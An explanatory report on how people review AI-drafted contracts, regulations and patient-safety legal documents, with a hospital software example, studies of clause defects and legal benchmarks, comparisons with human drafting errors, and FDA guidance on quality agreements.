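# Human review of AI-drafted contracts and legal documents where errors can cause serious harm

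## What is an AI-drafted contract, and how do people check it before use?

A contract is an agreement that courts will enforce, and a business contract often runs to dozens of pages of numbered provisions. Lawyers and their clients increasingly use a language model (software trained on large amounts of text to generate text on request) to write the first draft. An AI draft is a contract or other legal text that a language model has wholly or partly written and nobody has yet approved. Before anyone signs it, someone has to read it, compare it with what it should contain, and correct it.

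Careful reading matters more for contracts than for most business writing, because a contract can go unread for years and then determine who bears a large loss. A hospital may not open its software contract until the morning after an outage, when it is too late to fix a bad sentence and the hospital needs to know how quickly the supplier must restore the service and who pays for the harm.

### What clauses do, and how they depend on one another

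A clause is a part of a contract that deals with one matter, such as price, liability or termination. Most clauses create a duty or a right. For example, a clause may require the supplier to restore the service within four hours, or allow the customer to end the contract after three outages in a year. Other clauses set out in advance who bears a loss.

Few contract clauses can be understood without reading others. Suppose a private hospital in England pays a supplier £400,000 a year for hosted software, which runs on the supplier's computers and which hospital staff use over the internet. Clause 14 caps what the supplier must pay the hospital for failures in any year at "the Fees" for that year, and clause 1 defines Fees. If that definition covers the £250,000 licence charge but not the £150,000 support charge, the cap is more than a third lower, even though the wording of clause 14 is the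 same.

The cap also has carve-outs, which are exceptions written into a clause. One of them lifts the cap for any breach of "clause 11", the clause on patient data. Suppose somebody inserts a new clause 6 about staff training. The data clause becomes clause 12, and the publicity clause becomes clause 11. The liability clause still reads well, but if nobody corrects the reference, a leak of patient records that costs the hospital £3 million falls under the cap, and the hospital recovers £400,000 at most. Word processors can renumber such references automatically if the drafter has set them up as links, but a model's plain-text output contains no links.

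### How a model produces a draft

Drafting starts when a lawyer, or sometimes the manager who wants the product, tells the model what kind of contract to write and supplies the agreed terms, such as the parties, price, contract length and service levels. Many systems then search a library of templates or past contracts and add the relevant passages to the model's input, a step engineers call retrieval. The input may also include the organisation's playbook, which lists its preferred, acceptable and unacceptable wordings for each clause.

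*Some First Principles on Large Language Model Capabilities and Federal Rulemaking* (Ascher, 2026) explains in lay terms what to expect when the model then writes the draft. The paper is about government regulations, but the explanation also applies to contracts. A model generates text that is statistically likely given its training data, so the result is fluent, but how plausible a passage sounds is only loosely related to whether it is accurate. Because chance plays a part, the same instructions can produce different text on a second run. A model may also do badly on specific facts unless somebody has supplied the material. For example, if nobody tells the model that the hospital negotiated a four-hour restoration time, the draft may give eight hours, or "reasonable endeavours", and either will look normal to a reader who wasn't part of the negotiations.

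Retrieval reduces this problem but creates another. A past contract may come from a deal in which the organisation was the seller or had less bargaining power, and a new draft that reuses its wording will repeat those compromises.

The hospital's lawyer then corrects the draft and sends it to the supplier, whose lawyers return a redline, a version that shows every change from the earlier one. There may be several rounds, and either side may use a model to write its changes, so machine-written text can enter the contract at any stage. Even a thorough check of the first draft can't catch errors in clauses added later. Reading only the marked changes in a redline isn't enough either, because a change in one place can alter the meaning of an unmarked clause elsewhere.

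### Four things to check a draft against

Checking a contract involves at least four separate jobs, because there are four different things to compare the text with.

In one check, the reviewer compares the draft with the emails, price schedule and meeting notes in which the parties settled their terms. This can show, for example, that the draft sets a three-year term when the parties agreed to two. Even an expert lawyer couldn't find that error by reading the contract alone, but the person who negotiated the deal may spot it in seconds.

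Checking a contract against the law requires different knowledge. In England, the Unfair Contract Terms Act 1977 prevents a business from limiting its liability for death or injury caused by its own negligence, so a liability cap without an exception for those cases is unenforceable in them. These checks vary greatly in difficulty. Ascher points out that a government lawyer can check a model's claim that a rule fits the holding of one case, but would find it much harder to confirm that the rule fits all the relevant precedents. He concludes that agencies should not use a model's output when verifying it would take as much effort as doing the analysis from scratch. Similarly, confirming that a contract contains a term that a named statute requires is manageable, but confirming that nothing in it conflicts with any applicable law is close to open-ended.

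A lawful term that both sides have agreed to may still breach the playbook. For example, the hospital's playbook might rule out any cap below two years' fees. This comparison is the most mechanical of the four because the reviewer can read both texts, but the reviewer still has to judge whether different wording means the same thing.

Finally, reviewers check each clause against the rest of the document. They check whether each defined term has a definition and keeps one meaning throughout, whether cross-references lead to the right place, and whether one clause takes away what another gives. A reviewer who compared the liability clause only with the playbook would miss the broken reference to clause 11, because the clause exactly matches the playbook's preferred wording.

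### One hospital contract, from request to signature

Suppose the invented hospital's software records medication orders and warns staff about dangerous drug combinations. The head of pharmacy, who requests it, is the business owner, meaning the manager who will rely on the product and answer for its budget. Her request states what the software must do, how many people will use it, the supplier's quoted price and when it should go live.

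The hospital's lawyer turns the request into instructions, gives them to an AI with the playbook and a template, and gets a forty-page draft within minutes. He checks the parts lawyers usually handle, which are the liability cap and its exceptions, the grounds for termination, the definitions, and the cross-references. Then he sends the draft to other reviewers, because much of what could hurt the hospital is outside his expertise.

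The head of pharmacy compares the service description and the price schedule with what the supplier promised her. If the supplier demonstrated allergy warnings but the description covers only drug interactions, she is probably the only person who will notice. The privacy officer checks which patient data the supplier receives, what it may do with them, which subcontractors will see them, and what happens to them when the contract ends. Security staff check who can log in, how the supplier protects and backs up the data, how soon it must report a break-in, and whether the hospital may test its defences.

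A clinician reads the draft with patients in mind. Suppose it requires the supplier to fix any "critical fault" within four hours, and defines a critical fault as one that makes the software unavailable. That definition looks ordinary to a lawyer, but a doctor or pharmacist may see at once that software that displays the wrong dose is more dangerous than software that goes down, and that under this definition the supplier could take days to fix the dose error.

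The lawyer gathers the comments, settles any conflicts between them and sends the revised text to the supplier. When the redline comes back, each change should go to the person who handles that subject, but this step is easy to skip under time pressure. If the supplier changes the deadline for reporting break-ins from "within 24 hours" to "without undue delay", and the lawyer accepts this as a change of style, the security staff may never learn of it. At the end, somebody compares the clean copy with the last agreed version, reads it through once more and passes it for signature to an executive, who may well read only a summary.

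### How lawyers describe their own checking

In *LeMAJ (Legal LLM-as-a-Judge)*, Enguehard, Van Ermengem and colleagues (2025) asked four working lawyers, ranging from junior to five years after qualification, how they review another lawyer's work step by step and what makes that work satisfactory. The researchers, from the legal software company Robin AI and Amazon Web Services, wanted to build an automatic grader for answers to questions about contracts. Several of the lawyers' replies concern such answers, which a reviewer can check against a finished contract.

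One lawyer reads the answer beside the matching part of the contract and compares them sentence by sentence. Another starts with what the answer should contain. If the contract has five exceptions, this lawyer checks that all five appear. A third first checks whether the text answers the question, then clicks through to each cited passage, searches the contract for keywords in case relevant material is elsewhere, and finally scrolls through the whole contract. The fourth stresses reading the document as a whole and considering how separate provisions and definitions affect one another, then finishes by proofreading and cross-checking the figures.

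Comparing sentences with their source works well for finding wrong statements, but it doesn't help with omissions because there is no sentence to compare. Reviewers can look for omissions by counting expected items, searching for keywords and doing a final read-through, but each method has a weakness. For example, counting works only if the reviewer already knows the right number, and a search for "terminate" will miss a clause that lets either party "bring this agreement to an end".

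Enguehard and colleagues give an example of an answer to a question about payment terms. It correctly included where to find the payment schedule and that invoices are due after 45 days, but omitted that the supplier could suspend the service if the customer paid late, unless the two were disputing the payment. That omission might matter more to a hospital than the information the answer got right.

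Lawyers also seem to agree less about what is missing than about what is wrong. In a test with 150 answers about 12 contracts, pairs of legal experts agreed on an answer's correctness 77% of the time. They agreed on its relevance, a score that also covered critical omissions, 53% of the time. When the researchers split each answer into single statements and the experts marked each one, agreement rose to 88% on correctness but only to 54% on relevance.

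Four interviews are limited evidence, and a new contract is harder to check than an answer about an existing one because reviewers have no finished text to compare it with to find omissions. They have to work out what the contract should include from the deal, the law, the playbook and the experience of people like the head of pharmacy.

### How common AI drafting has become

Most lawyers in recent surveys use AI in some form, though the published figures seldom separate drafting from other work. The State Bar of Texas (2026) found that use among Texas attorneys had risen from 30% in 2024 to 62%, most commonly for legal research. Figures for whole firms are lower because the test is stricter. *Full Generative AI Rollout More Than Doubles at US Law Firms* (Blake, 2026) reports a finding by the ranking publisher Best Lawyers that 28% of US firms with 20 or more lawyers had fully implemented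 generative AI across several practice areas, up from 11% a year earlier. Among firms with 150 or more lawyers, 56% had done so. Of these larger firms, 95% had clear policies for using AI in client matters, compared with 26% of solo lawyers.

Companies' in-house lawyers appear to use AI somewhat more often than law firm lawyers do. In Law360's *What Attorneys Really Think About AI* (2026), a survey of 506 attorneys, 56% of in-house lawyers and 47% of firm lawyers used AI three or more times a week, and creating documents was among the top four uses. About a third of the firm lawyers had received no AI training. The in-house figure is based on only 111 people, and LexisNexis, which sells AI tools to lawyers, owns Law360.

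The clearest 2026 figure for drafting comes from a LexisNexis UK survey, in which 53% of respondents used AI for drafting (Today's Conveyancer, 2026). As a vendor, LexisNexis has an interest in reporting a high figure, and "drafting" may mean anything from a letter to a merger agreement. AI drafting is probably now ordinary in legal practice, but these surveys don't show how many signed contracts began as AI drafts.

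Public bodies tend to publish lists of uses instead of rates. Global Government Forum's *US transport department 'to use AI to draft regulations'* (2026) reports that the General Services Administration, which buys for the US government, uses AI to help draft market research summaries. Ascher notes that the Treasury has reported a tool that drafts regulatory documents. However, much of the activity around regulations involves tasks other than drafting. *AI Push in Rulemaking Adds New Legal Risks for Federal Agencies* (Lee, 2026) describes agencies that use or test AI mainly to sort public comments on proposed rules.

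### Government rules as AI drafts

In January 2026 ProPublica reported that the US Department of Transportation planned to use Google's Gemini model to draft federal transport regulations, which cover matters such as aircraft safety and gas pipelines. The evidence is good, though it comes from one newsroom. It includes department records, notes of a leadership meeting, and interviews with six staff members, one of whom said the department had already used AI on an unpublished aviation rule. The department did not respond to a request for comment.

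According to the meeting notes, the department's general counsel, Gregory Zerzan, wanted to go from an idea to a complete draft in 30 days, ready for the White House office that reviews regulations. He told colleagues, "We want good enough," and said that getting a draft out of Gemini shouldn't take more than 20 minutes.

The review proposed at that stage was limited. At a demonstration in December 2025, the presenter told staff that Gemini could do 80% to 90% of the work of writing regulations, and one employee understood that the staff's job would be to "proofread this machine product". Proofreading is only a small part of the review a legal text needs. During the demonstration, Gemini produced something that resembled a notice of proposed rulemaking but, as one staff member recalled, seemed to lack the actual text of the regulation. The department had also lost nearly 4,000 of its 57,000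 employees, including more than 100 attorneys, since the change of administration. Ascher argues that an agency should produce only as much AI text as its people can review, but these numbers suggest the department was losing people who could review drafts while planning to rely more on AI to write them.

The U.S. Department of Transportation's AI policy (2026) requires a "qualified and responsible employee" to review and validate the results when staff use AI for "a final DOT action document", which would seem to include a final rule. The policy does not specify what validation involves or how long it should take. It also requires the department to delete prompts and outputs after seven days, unless they count as official records, which staff must move to a separate system. Ascher recommends that anyone who reviews AI text have the prompts in front of them, so they can check whether the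 instructions steered the model towards a conclusion. Even on Zerzan's 30-day schedule, a reviewer who came to the draft in the final week could find that the prompts behind its first version had already been deleted.

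## What goes wrong in AI-drafted clauses, and how often?

Mistakes in AI drafts are seldom obvious. The grammar is correct and the headings come in the usual order, and most mistakes are omissions or vague wording. In one of the most detailed counts, *Beyond Accuracy and Surface Fluency* (Narayanan and Singh, 2026) found serious defects in about 23% of almost 9,000 clauses written by four small, cheap language models. Larger models very probably do better, but even the best rarely finish a piece of legal work without missing something.

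### Five kinds of defect

The errors people most associate with AI are false statements, such as a wrong figure, an invented statute or the wrong company name. In one task of a drafting test that the research group LegalBenchmarks published in September 2025, drafters had to take the parties' details from a screenshot. The legal technology site LawNext reported that every AI tool gave incomplete or inaccurate company details.

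Some defects are omissions. One model in Narayanan and Singh's study capped the provider's liability at the "fees paid under this agreement" but included no exceptions for fraud, breach of confidentiality or infringement of intellectual property. If the invented hospital signed that clause, the cap would be the same whether the provider had leaked every patient record or had been offline for a week.

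Other wording is suitable only for some deals. "Services are provided as-is" is common in American software contracts between businesses. It would largely fail in a contract with a British consumer, because under the Consumer Rights Act 2015 a trader can't exclude its duty to provide a service with reasonable care and skill. A reviewer has to know who the customer is to notice the problem.

Conflicts between clauses are harder to see because each clause looks normal by itself. The test documents in *A Universal Cliff and a Design Fingerprint* (2026) include a contract in which one clause sends all disputes to the Singapore International Arbitration Centre and another gives the Tokyo District Court exclusive jurisdiction over termination. Researchers planted that conflict, but real parties make the same mistake. *Better Call CLAUSE* (2025), a study of contract defects, cites Coinbase v. Suski,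 a US Supreme Court case in which two agreements between the same parties conflicted over whether an arbitrator or a court would settle disputes.

Finally, a clause may state a duty so vaguely that nobody can tell whether a party has met it. One of the models wrote "Disputes shall be resolved appropriately between the parties", which names no court, no governing law and no steps to follow. Another wrote a promise of "industry-standard security measures", and a supplier could later argue that almost anything met that standard. Lawyers sometimes choose a loose standard on purpose, such as "reasonable endeavours". English courts have decided many cases about that phrase, so a lawyer can estimate what it requires, but no comparable body of cases explains "appropriately".

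These kinds of error overlap. The sentence about disputes is vague, and it also omits the governing law. *Better Call CLAUSE* groups errors differently, with classes for ambiguity and omission, and splits conflicts into direct contradictions, misused terms and structural flaws such as broken cross-references. The five kinds used here are practical because they call for different checks. A reviewer can find false statements by comparing the draft with its source, and conflicts by comparing clauses with each other. Finding omissions and wording from the wrong context takes knowledge from outside the draft.

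### How Narayanan and Singh tested the models

The four models were OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Nano, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 Flash and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. All are fast, inexpensive models that a company might build into a tool for drafting large numbers of contracts. Narayanan and Singh chose 22 types of clause common in technology contracts, including confidentiality, indemnity (a promise to cover someone else's losses), insurance, service outages and termination.

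They also listed 34 failure modes, or specific ways a clause can go wrong, in eight families that include legal invalidity, incompleteness, internal inconsistency and a poor fit with the deal. Each prompt combined one clause type, one failure mode and one kind of customer (a business, a consumer or a government body). For example, a prompt might ask for a liability clause in a consumer contract where the likely failure was a missing exception.

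That makes 22 × 34 × 3 = 2,244 prompts, so a full set from four models would be 8,976 clauses. Qwen failed to produce some of them. Narayanan and Singh give the number of scored clauses as 8,956 in one place, but their risk table adds up to 8,869. The percentages below are based on 8,869. The difference is about 1%, too small to affect the overall result.

Three AI models then acted as judges. Each judge scored every clause from 1 (ready for use) to 5 (void, illegal or very likely to end in litigation) on nine dimensions:

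- legal soundness
- clarity
- completeness
- fit with the deal
- compliance with regulation
- allocation of risk
- coherence with the rest of the contract
- drafting form
- stability when the prompt changes

The judges then ranked one another's assessments without knowing who wrote them, and the top-ranked assessment became the official one. People checked about 10% of the clauses, with extra attention to those that looked most serious.

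### Why the worst score decides

Narayanan and Singh don't average the nine scores. They give each clause the level of its worst dimension, a rule they call the Max Severity Principle. Severity here means how much harm a defect would do if somebody used the text as it stands. If the nine scores are s₁ to s₉, the clause's risk level is

R = max(s₁, s₂, …, s₉).

The liability cap with no exception for fraud might score 1 on eight dimensions, because it is clear, grammatical and well suited to the deal, and 4 on completeness. The average is (8 × 1 + 4) / 9 = 1.33, which looks close to perfect. Under the worst-dimension rule, the clause gets a 4, and someone must fix it before use.

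The rule suits contracts because a good score on one dimension doesn't make up for a bad score on another. If a clause prevents a hospital from recovering its losses after a data leak, the hospital isn't helped by how well the clause is written. Averaging would also make language models look better than they should, since they tend to do best on form and structure.

But taking the maximum also amplifies judges' mistakes. If a judge wrongly gives a 4 on a random 2% of the dimensions it scores, then about 17% of sound clauses (1 − 0.98⁹) would end up at level 4, because each clause is scored on nine dimensions. A single wrong 4 would barely change an average. One of the nine dimensions, stability when the prompt changes, is also hard to judge from one clause, and under this rule a guess about it can set the level of the whole clause.

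The rule also can't distinguish a clause with one serious defect from a clause with nine, so it can help decide whether a clause needs a lawyer but is little help in estimating how much work the lawyer will have.

### How the clauses scored

Of the 8,869 clauses, 23.9% were at level 1 (ready for use) and 16.8% were at level 2 (generally safe). The largest group, 36.3%, was at level 3 (ambiguous or prone to risk). Another 22.9% were at level 4 (problematic or potentially unenforceable), and only seven clauses were at level 5. About 59% of the clauses needed at least some legal correction.

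The differences between models were large. The last four columns of this table show the share of clauses at levels 4 and 5, first overall and then by kind of customer.

| Model | Ready for use | Levels 4–5, all | Business | Consumer | Government |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 42.6% | 12.8% | 14.7% | 14.7% | 9.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 30.0% | 25.6% | 25.1% | 29.9% | 21.4% |
| Qwen 3.5 Flash | 13.3% | 25.5% | 22.8% | 31.3% | 22.2% |
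| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 9.3% | 27.9% | 25.7% | 32.9% | 24.8% |

Claude Haiku and Qwen produced almost the same share of seriously defective clauses, but Claude Haiku produced more than twice as many ready-to-use clauses. A lawyer would therefore spend more time on Qwen's drafts.

The models did worst overall on consumer contracts. Narayanan and Singh attribute this mainly to clauses that push too much risk onto the customer, through broad disclaimers, weak remedies or terms the provider can change without the customer's agreement. One example reads "User waives all legal claims permanently", which few courts would enforce against a consumer. The models did best on government contracts, perhaps because public procurement follows more standard forms.

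In contracts between businesses, the hardest clauses were those on intellectual property, indemnity, limits on liability, outages and termination. These clauses determine who pays when something goes wrong, and the right terms depend heavily on the deal. Nearly all of them matter to a hospital buying software. One outage clause included the words "Provider may modify services at any time", which would let a supplier remove the drug-interaction warnings the hospital bought the software for.

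The models did best on fit with the deal, coherence and drafting form, and worst on stability, regulatory compliance, allocation of risk and clarity. Clarity covers precision as well as readability, so a clause can be easy to read and still score low because its meaning is unsettled. For example, a severability clause says what happens to the rest of a contract if a court strikes out one part. One that a model drafted referred to an interpretation "informed by the parties' good faith reliance on their respective internal knowledge bases". This sounds like legal language, but it is hard to say how a judge would apply it.

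Narayanan and Singh also grouped the results by the skill each prompt tested. Prompts about compliance and jurisdiction had the worst average risk level, 3.04, and prompts about ethics, privacy and accountability had the best, 2.01. Yet privacy clauses are on their list of types that are often high-risk. They attribute the good average to the amount of standard privacy language in the models' training data. That would fit both results, because familiar wording covers general principles well but handles specific details badly. For example, one model wrote that the "Provider may process user data as necessary", without giving a purpose or a limit.

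### From one clause to a whole contract

A defect rate per clause understates the problem for someone who has to sign the whole document. Suppose GPT-5.4 Nano, the best of the four, drafts a contract with one clause of each of the 22 types, and 12.8% of its clauses fall in the two worst levels. The expected number of seriously defective clauses is 22 × 0.128, or about 2.8. If defects occur independently, the chance that the contract has none is

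(1 − 0.128)²² ≈ 0.05.

So about one contract in 20 would have no serious defects. At Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite's rate of 27.9%, a contract would have about 6 serious defects on average, and fewer than one contract in 1,000 would have none.

The average of 2.8 holds whether or not defects are independent, but the 5% assumes they are, which is unlikely to be quite right. A basic error about the deal, such as drafting for the seller when the client is the buyer, will probably spoil several clauses at once, so the same number of defects would be concentrated in fewer contracts. If half of all contracts were easy, with a 3% defect rate per clause, and half were hard, with 22.6%, the overall rate would still be 12.8%. But about 26% of contracts, rather than 5%, would have no serious defect, and nearly all of those would be easy ones.

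If serious defects cluster, a reviewer who finds two in the first ten clauses should expect more in the rest and either slow down or request a new draft with better instructions.

### How far the clause study can be trusted

The 12.8% figure doesn't predict what an ordinary user would get, because every prompt targeted a known way of failing, and a company's everyday requests would include many easier ones. The models also wrote each clause separately, apparently without a template, a playbook or the rest of the contract, so a drafting system that supplies those materials should omit less. But testing single clauses almost completely misses one of the five kinds of defect, conflicts between clauses.

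The judging is a weaker part of the study. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite was both one of the four models under test and one of the three judges. This overlap probably did little to distort the results, since Gemini came last on both main measures, and any favouritism would mean that its true results were even worse. Another judge, GPT-OSS-120B, comes from OpenAI, as does the winning model, and may have favoured it. Narayanan and Singh leave studies of agreement between reviewers to future work, so it is hard to know how often a lawyer would have confirmed a judge's rating of level 4.

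Some of the wording that Narayanan and Singh present as defective also appears in contracts that experienced lawyers negotiate. They list "reasonable efforts" as a problem phrase in confidentiality clauses and "as-is" as one in warranties. Whether these are defects depends on which side the drafter represents and on the governing law, and the study isn't tied to any one country's law. They accept that practitioners may reasonably disagree about such points.

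At least one published figure is probably wrong. The consumer contracts table lists 47.9% of GPT-5.4 Nano's clauses as ready to use, but the model's overall average and the average for all consumer clauses each imply about 37%. The figures for serious defects, which matter more, are consistent.

The ranking of the models and the pattern of defects are more reliable than the exact rates. The gap between GPT-5.4 Nano and the other three is about 13 percentage points across more than 2,000 clauses per model. That is much too large to be chance, though a bias shared by the judges could have widened it. The examples, which readers can check themselves, also fit the finding that models imitate the form of a contract better than its substance.

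### Do stronger models make fewer errors?

The best evidence on leading models comes from the Legal Agent Benchmark, a set of legal tasks from Harvey, a company that sells AI tools to lawyers. An AI agent (a model that can open files, run searches and edit documents) receives a folder of documents and an instruction, and must produce finished work such as a report or a redline. Legal experts wrote a list of requirements for each task, and the agent passes only if its work meets every one. The tasks span 24 areas of law, so only some involve contracts.

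This all-or-nothing rule resembles the worst-dimension rule, but Narayanan and Singh grade how serious a defect is. Harvey's rule counts any missed requirement as a failure, even one that a client might never notice.

In Harvey's first results on the Legal Agent Benchmark, from May 2026, the best model fully passed 7.1% of tasks (Grupen, Pereyra and Pereyra, *Initial Results on Legal Agent Benchmark*, 2026). Six months later, the model-testing company Vals AI ran the benchmark, and Google's Gemini 4 Argon came first with 27.1% (*HLAB-Vals-1.1*, 2026). Harvey had removed 17 unsolvable requirements in the meantime, so the two figures aren't strictly comparable, but that change can't explain much of such a large improvement.

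The same model met 96.3% of the individual requirements. Both figures can be true because small failure rates add up, as they did for the 22-clause contract. If a task had 35 independent requirements and a model had a 96.3% chance of meeting each one, it would meet all of them about 27% of the time. A reviewer who checks only a few points in such a draft will probably find nothing wrong, even though the draft probably contains an error.

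General ability is a poor guide to which model does this well. In the Vals AI results, Claude Fable 5.2, one of the strongest models available in late 2026, fully passed only 5.0% of tasks and cost about $19 per task. Meta's Muse Ember passed 25.0% and cost 12 cents per task.

A second company, Artificial Analysis, has run the benchmark with AI judges that also compare each piece of work with the source documents. In its *Harvey LAB-AA v1.1 Benchmark*, a task scores zero if the work contains a material hallucination, meaning an invention that would mislead a reader about something substantive. The leading system, OpenAI's Astra for Law 6.2, scored 20.8%. It produced about three material hallucinations per 100 tasks, so almost all of its failures must have had other causes, such as leaving out or mishandling something the task required.

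Other models fail differently. Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 met 96.0% of the requirements, compared with 94.4% for Astra for Law, but its drafts were less truthful. It produced 1.68 material hallucinations per task and scored only 8.9%. Reviewers should concentrate on what is missing from an Astra for Law draft. With a Muse Spark draft, they would also have to check every stated fact against its source.

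Evidence about contracts is thinner. *Extending Harvey's Legal Agent Bench to In-House Contracting* (Grupen, Pereyra and Pereyra, June 2026) announced 500 new tasks on drafting and negotiating contracts but gave no scores. One task supplies a services agreement after several rounds of redlines, along with the earlier versions, the playbook and emails that record what each side has conceded. The other party has just made new demands, including uncapped indemnities and a 50% fee for early termination. The agent has to work out which points the parties have already settled, which it may negotiate and which it must refer to a person. An agent could write flawless clauses and still fail by giving away a point its side had already won.

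A smaller Japanese test measures whether a draft follows the deal. In *XLaw-JP-27B* (2026), a medium-sized model with extra training in Japanese law wrote whole contracts from term sheets, which list the main agreed terms. The researchers checked whether each row of the term sheet appeared in the contract and whether the contract was consistent with it. On six contracts kept out of its training, the model scored 0.829 out of 1. Six contracts are too few for a precise rate, but losing about a sixth of the credit is a poor result for a seemingly routine task in which the terms were already listed.

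If someone repeated the clause study with leading models, far fewer than 12.8% of the clauses would probably fall in the two worst levels. A fair share of long contracts would probably still contain a serious defect, because a long contract has so many places where one can occur.

### One good clause doesn't guarantee the next

Companies that try a drafting tool usually start to rely on it after seeing a few results they like, which is risky if the tool's quality varies from one attempt to the next. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) measured this kind of variation with 544 short tasks that people find easy, such as counting the mugs in a photograph or following a rule for rearranging letters. The tasks come in sets of four close variants.

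On a single attempt, the top five models answered 96% to 98% of the tasks correctly. Kelly and colleagues then asked how often a model would be right on all 16 attempts at a set, four at each of its four variants. Those five models averaged 85.8%. So on about one set in seven, a model that could do this kind of task would still get it wrong at least once.

The drop would be much larger if errors were independent. A model that is right 97% of the time would then get all 16 attempts right in only 61% of cases (0.97¹⁶). The actual figure is higher because errors cluster, so a model fails repeatedly on some tasks and hardly ever on others. Contract defects may well cluster too, which is another reason to think the 5% estimate for a defect-free contract is too low.

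None of these tasks involves drafting, and 73% of the wrong answers were on visual perception tasks, so the exact numbers don't apply to contracts. Kelly and colleagues also kept only tasks that at least one model had already failed. But a legal team could easily use their method by asking a tool for the same liability clause ten times, with different party names and small changes in the instructions, and counting how many versions include the fraud carve-out.

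### How often lawyers make mistakes

Human drafts have defects too. In the LegalBenchmarks study, one of the few to compare human and AI drafting directly, Anna Guo and colleagues gave 30 drafting tasks to 13 AI tools and to in-house commercial lawyers with an average of ten years' experience. A draft counted as reliable if it was factually accurate and legally adequate. The lawyers produced reliable drafts in 56.7% of tasks. The best lawyer did so in 70%, and the best tool, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, in 73.3%.

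The best AI tool produced reliable drafts on 22 of 30 tasks (73.3%) and the best lawyer on 21 (70%), a difference of one task, despite headlines that AI had beaten the lawyers. The weakest tool scored 44%, so the choice of tool mattered far more than the choice between a typical tool and a typical lawyer. All of these tools are more than a year old, and the study is mainly of historical interest as a record of when AI drafts reached about the level of a lawyer's quick first attempt. The lawyers took nearly 13 minutes per task, much less than a careful lawyer would spend on an important clause.

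The lawyers and the AI tools made different kinds of error. One lawyer wrote "9%" instead of "10%" in a penalty clause, a slip that none of the tools made. In tasks with serious legal risks, the specialised legal tools added an explicit warning to 83% of their drafts and the general tools to 55%, while the lawyers added none. This comparison may be a little unfair, because a lawyer asked for a clause may save such warnings for a conversation with the client. The lawyers were better at understanding what the client wanted and at avoiding unnecessary concessions.

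Lawyers who used AI produced slightly more reliable drafts than lawyers or AI tools working alone. Artificial Lawyer's *AI Tools Sometimes Better Than Human Lawyers* puts their reliability at 61.5%, against an average of 57% for the AI tools. Nearly four in ten drafts were therefore still unreliable after a lawyer and an AI tool had both worked on them.

The largest recent count of errors that remain in signed contracts is Spellbook's *Humans Hallucinate Too. 60% of SEC-Filed Contracts Contain Errors*, published in June 2026. Spellbook sells AI software for reviewing contracts, so it profits if readers conclude that human review is poor. The company ran its own software on 3,019 signed contracts that more than 500 public companies had filed with the US Securities and Exchange Commission between 2005 and 2026.

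The software found at least one problem in 60% of the contracts, and 3,661 problems in total. Most were minor. Spellbook classed 94 as high-risk, meaning that they changed the agreement in a way that substantially hurt at least one party. There were about three high-risk problems for every 100 contracts. The rate was 2 per 100 for licence and service agreements, the type a hospital would sign for software, and 15 per 100 for note purchase agreements, under which investors buy a company's debt. Spellbook's press release, *Humans Hallucinate too. 60% of Public Company Contracts Contain Errors* (2026), gives the high-risk share as 40% of the problems, but 94 of 3,661 is about one in 40, so the release may have misstated the figure.

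In these examples, people made most of the same kinds of drafting error as language models. One loan agreement gave the borrowing limit as $1,560,000 in words and $1,750,000 in figures. Another promised a higher interest rate after default but never stated the rate. A purchase agreement required the parties to take every dispute to the Texas courts, and the text immediately after that required binding arbitration.

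Spellbook's 0.03 high-risk problems per contract and the 2.8 seriously defective clauses in the calculation for GPT-5.4 Nano measure different things, so the gap between them does not show that people draft about 90 times better. Spellbook's contracts had already been negotiated and reviewed by both sides, while the AI clauses were raw first drafts. Spellbook also ran its software in a cautious mode and counted only mistakes visible in the document itself, not whether a company had given away too much. A liability cap with no exception for fraud could count as a serious defect in Narayanan and Singh's study, but Spellbook's method would probably treat it as a term the parties had chosen.

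## How is AI-drafted text that affects patient safety checked?

Doctors and lawyers usually check AI-drafted medical text by reading it and judging whether it seems right. The evidence so far suggests that someone also has to trace each statement to its source and look for what is missing.

### How legal wording reaches a patient

Before an operation, patients sign a consent form that describes the procedure and its risks. They never see most other legal documents that affect their safety.

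A clinical trial agreement is a contract between a sponsor, usually a drug company, and the hospital that runs the trial. It sets how quickly the hospital must tell the sponsor about a serious side effect, and who pays if the drug injures a participant. Suppose the consent form promises free treatment for any injury, but the agreement makes the sponsor pay only for injuries that the drug "directly" caused. Each document looks fine by itself, but a participant with any other injury may find that nobody has agreed to pay for the treatment.

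Contracts for medical devices and software specify who must report a fault, to whom, and how quickly. A drug company that hires another firm to make or test its product needs a quality agreement, which divides the safety work between them.

### What a quality agreement has to settle

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has published detailed advice on quality agreements. FDA's *Contract Manufacturing Arrangements for Drugs* (2016) isn't binding, but a reviewer can use it as a list of questions to ask of any draft:

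- Who approves or rejects each batch, and who releases the drug for sale?
- How does the manufacturer report a departure from the agreed process, and who investigates it?
- When may the drug's owner audit the factory, both routinely and after a problem?
- Who maintains the equipment and confirms that it works?
- Which changes need the owner's approval first, and which can the manufacturer make without telling anyone?
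- How do the parties tell each other about complaints, recalls and reports of side effects?
- Whom does each side contact?

FDA recommends keeping these matters apart from prices and limits on liability, preferably in a separate document. It also recommends that each company's quality unit, the staff who approve or reject products, take an active part in the drafting. A lawyer who has a model draft a quality agreement and then reviews it alone would leave out the quality staff FDA wants involved.

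A draft can cover every question on the list and still leave patients at risk. In one of FDA's hypothetical cases, a factory makes an injectable drug despite broken equipment and leaking seals. The quality agreement makes the drug's owner responsible for maintenance, so it would pass a review that checked only whether someone was named for that job. But the owner has done no maintenance, and the factory has kept making the drug. In FDA's view, both companies appear to have broken the law, because neither can sign away its legal duty to make drugs safely.

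In another case, a manufacturer finds that its powder mixture keeps separating and only a redesigned process will fix it. The agreement requires the owner's approval for such a change, the owner refuses, and production continues with the flawed process. The approval clause is clear, but it doesn't cover what happens after a refusal. A safer draft would require the manufacturer to stop production if the owner rejects a change needed to fix the product.

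### When nobody checks

In April 2026 FDA sent a small US manufacturer, Purolea Cosmetics Lab, a warning letter that included a section on inappropriate use of AI. The owner had told inspectors that she used AI agents to write product specifications, procedures and production records so that the firm would comply with FDA's rules. According to Outsourced Pharma (2026), the firm hadn't known that the law required process validation, which means showing that a manufacturing process reliably produces what it should. DLA Piper's *FDA warning letter highlights risks of using AI in drug manufacturing* (2026) reports that staff blamed the AI agent for not telling them about some legal requirements.

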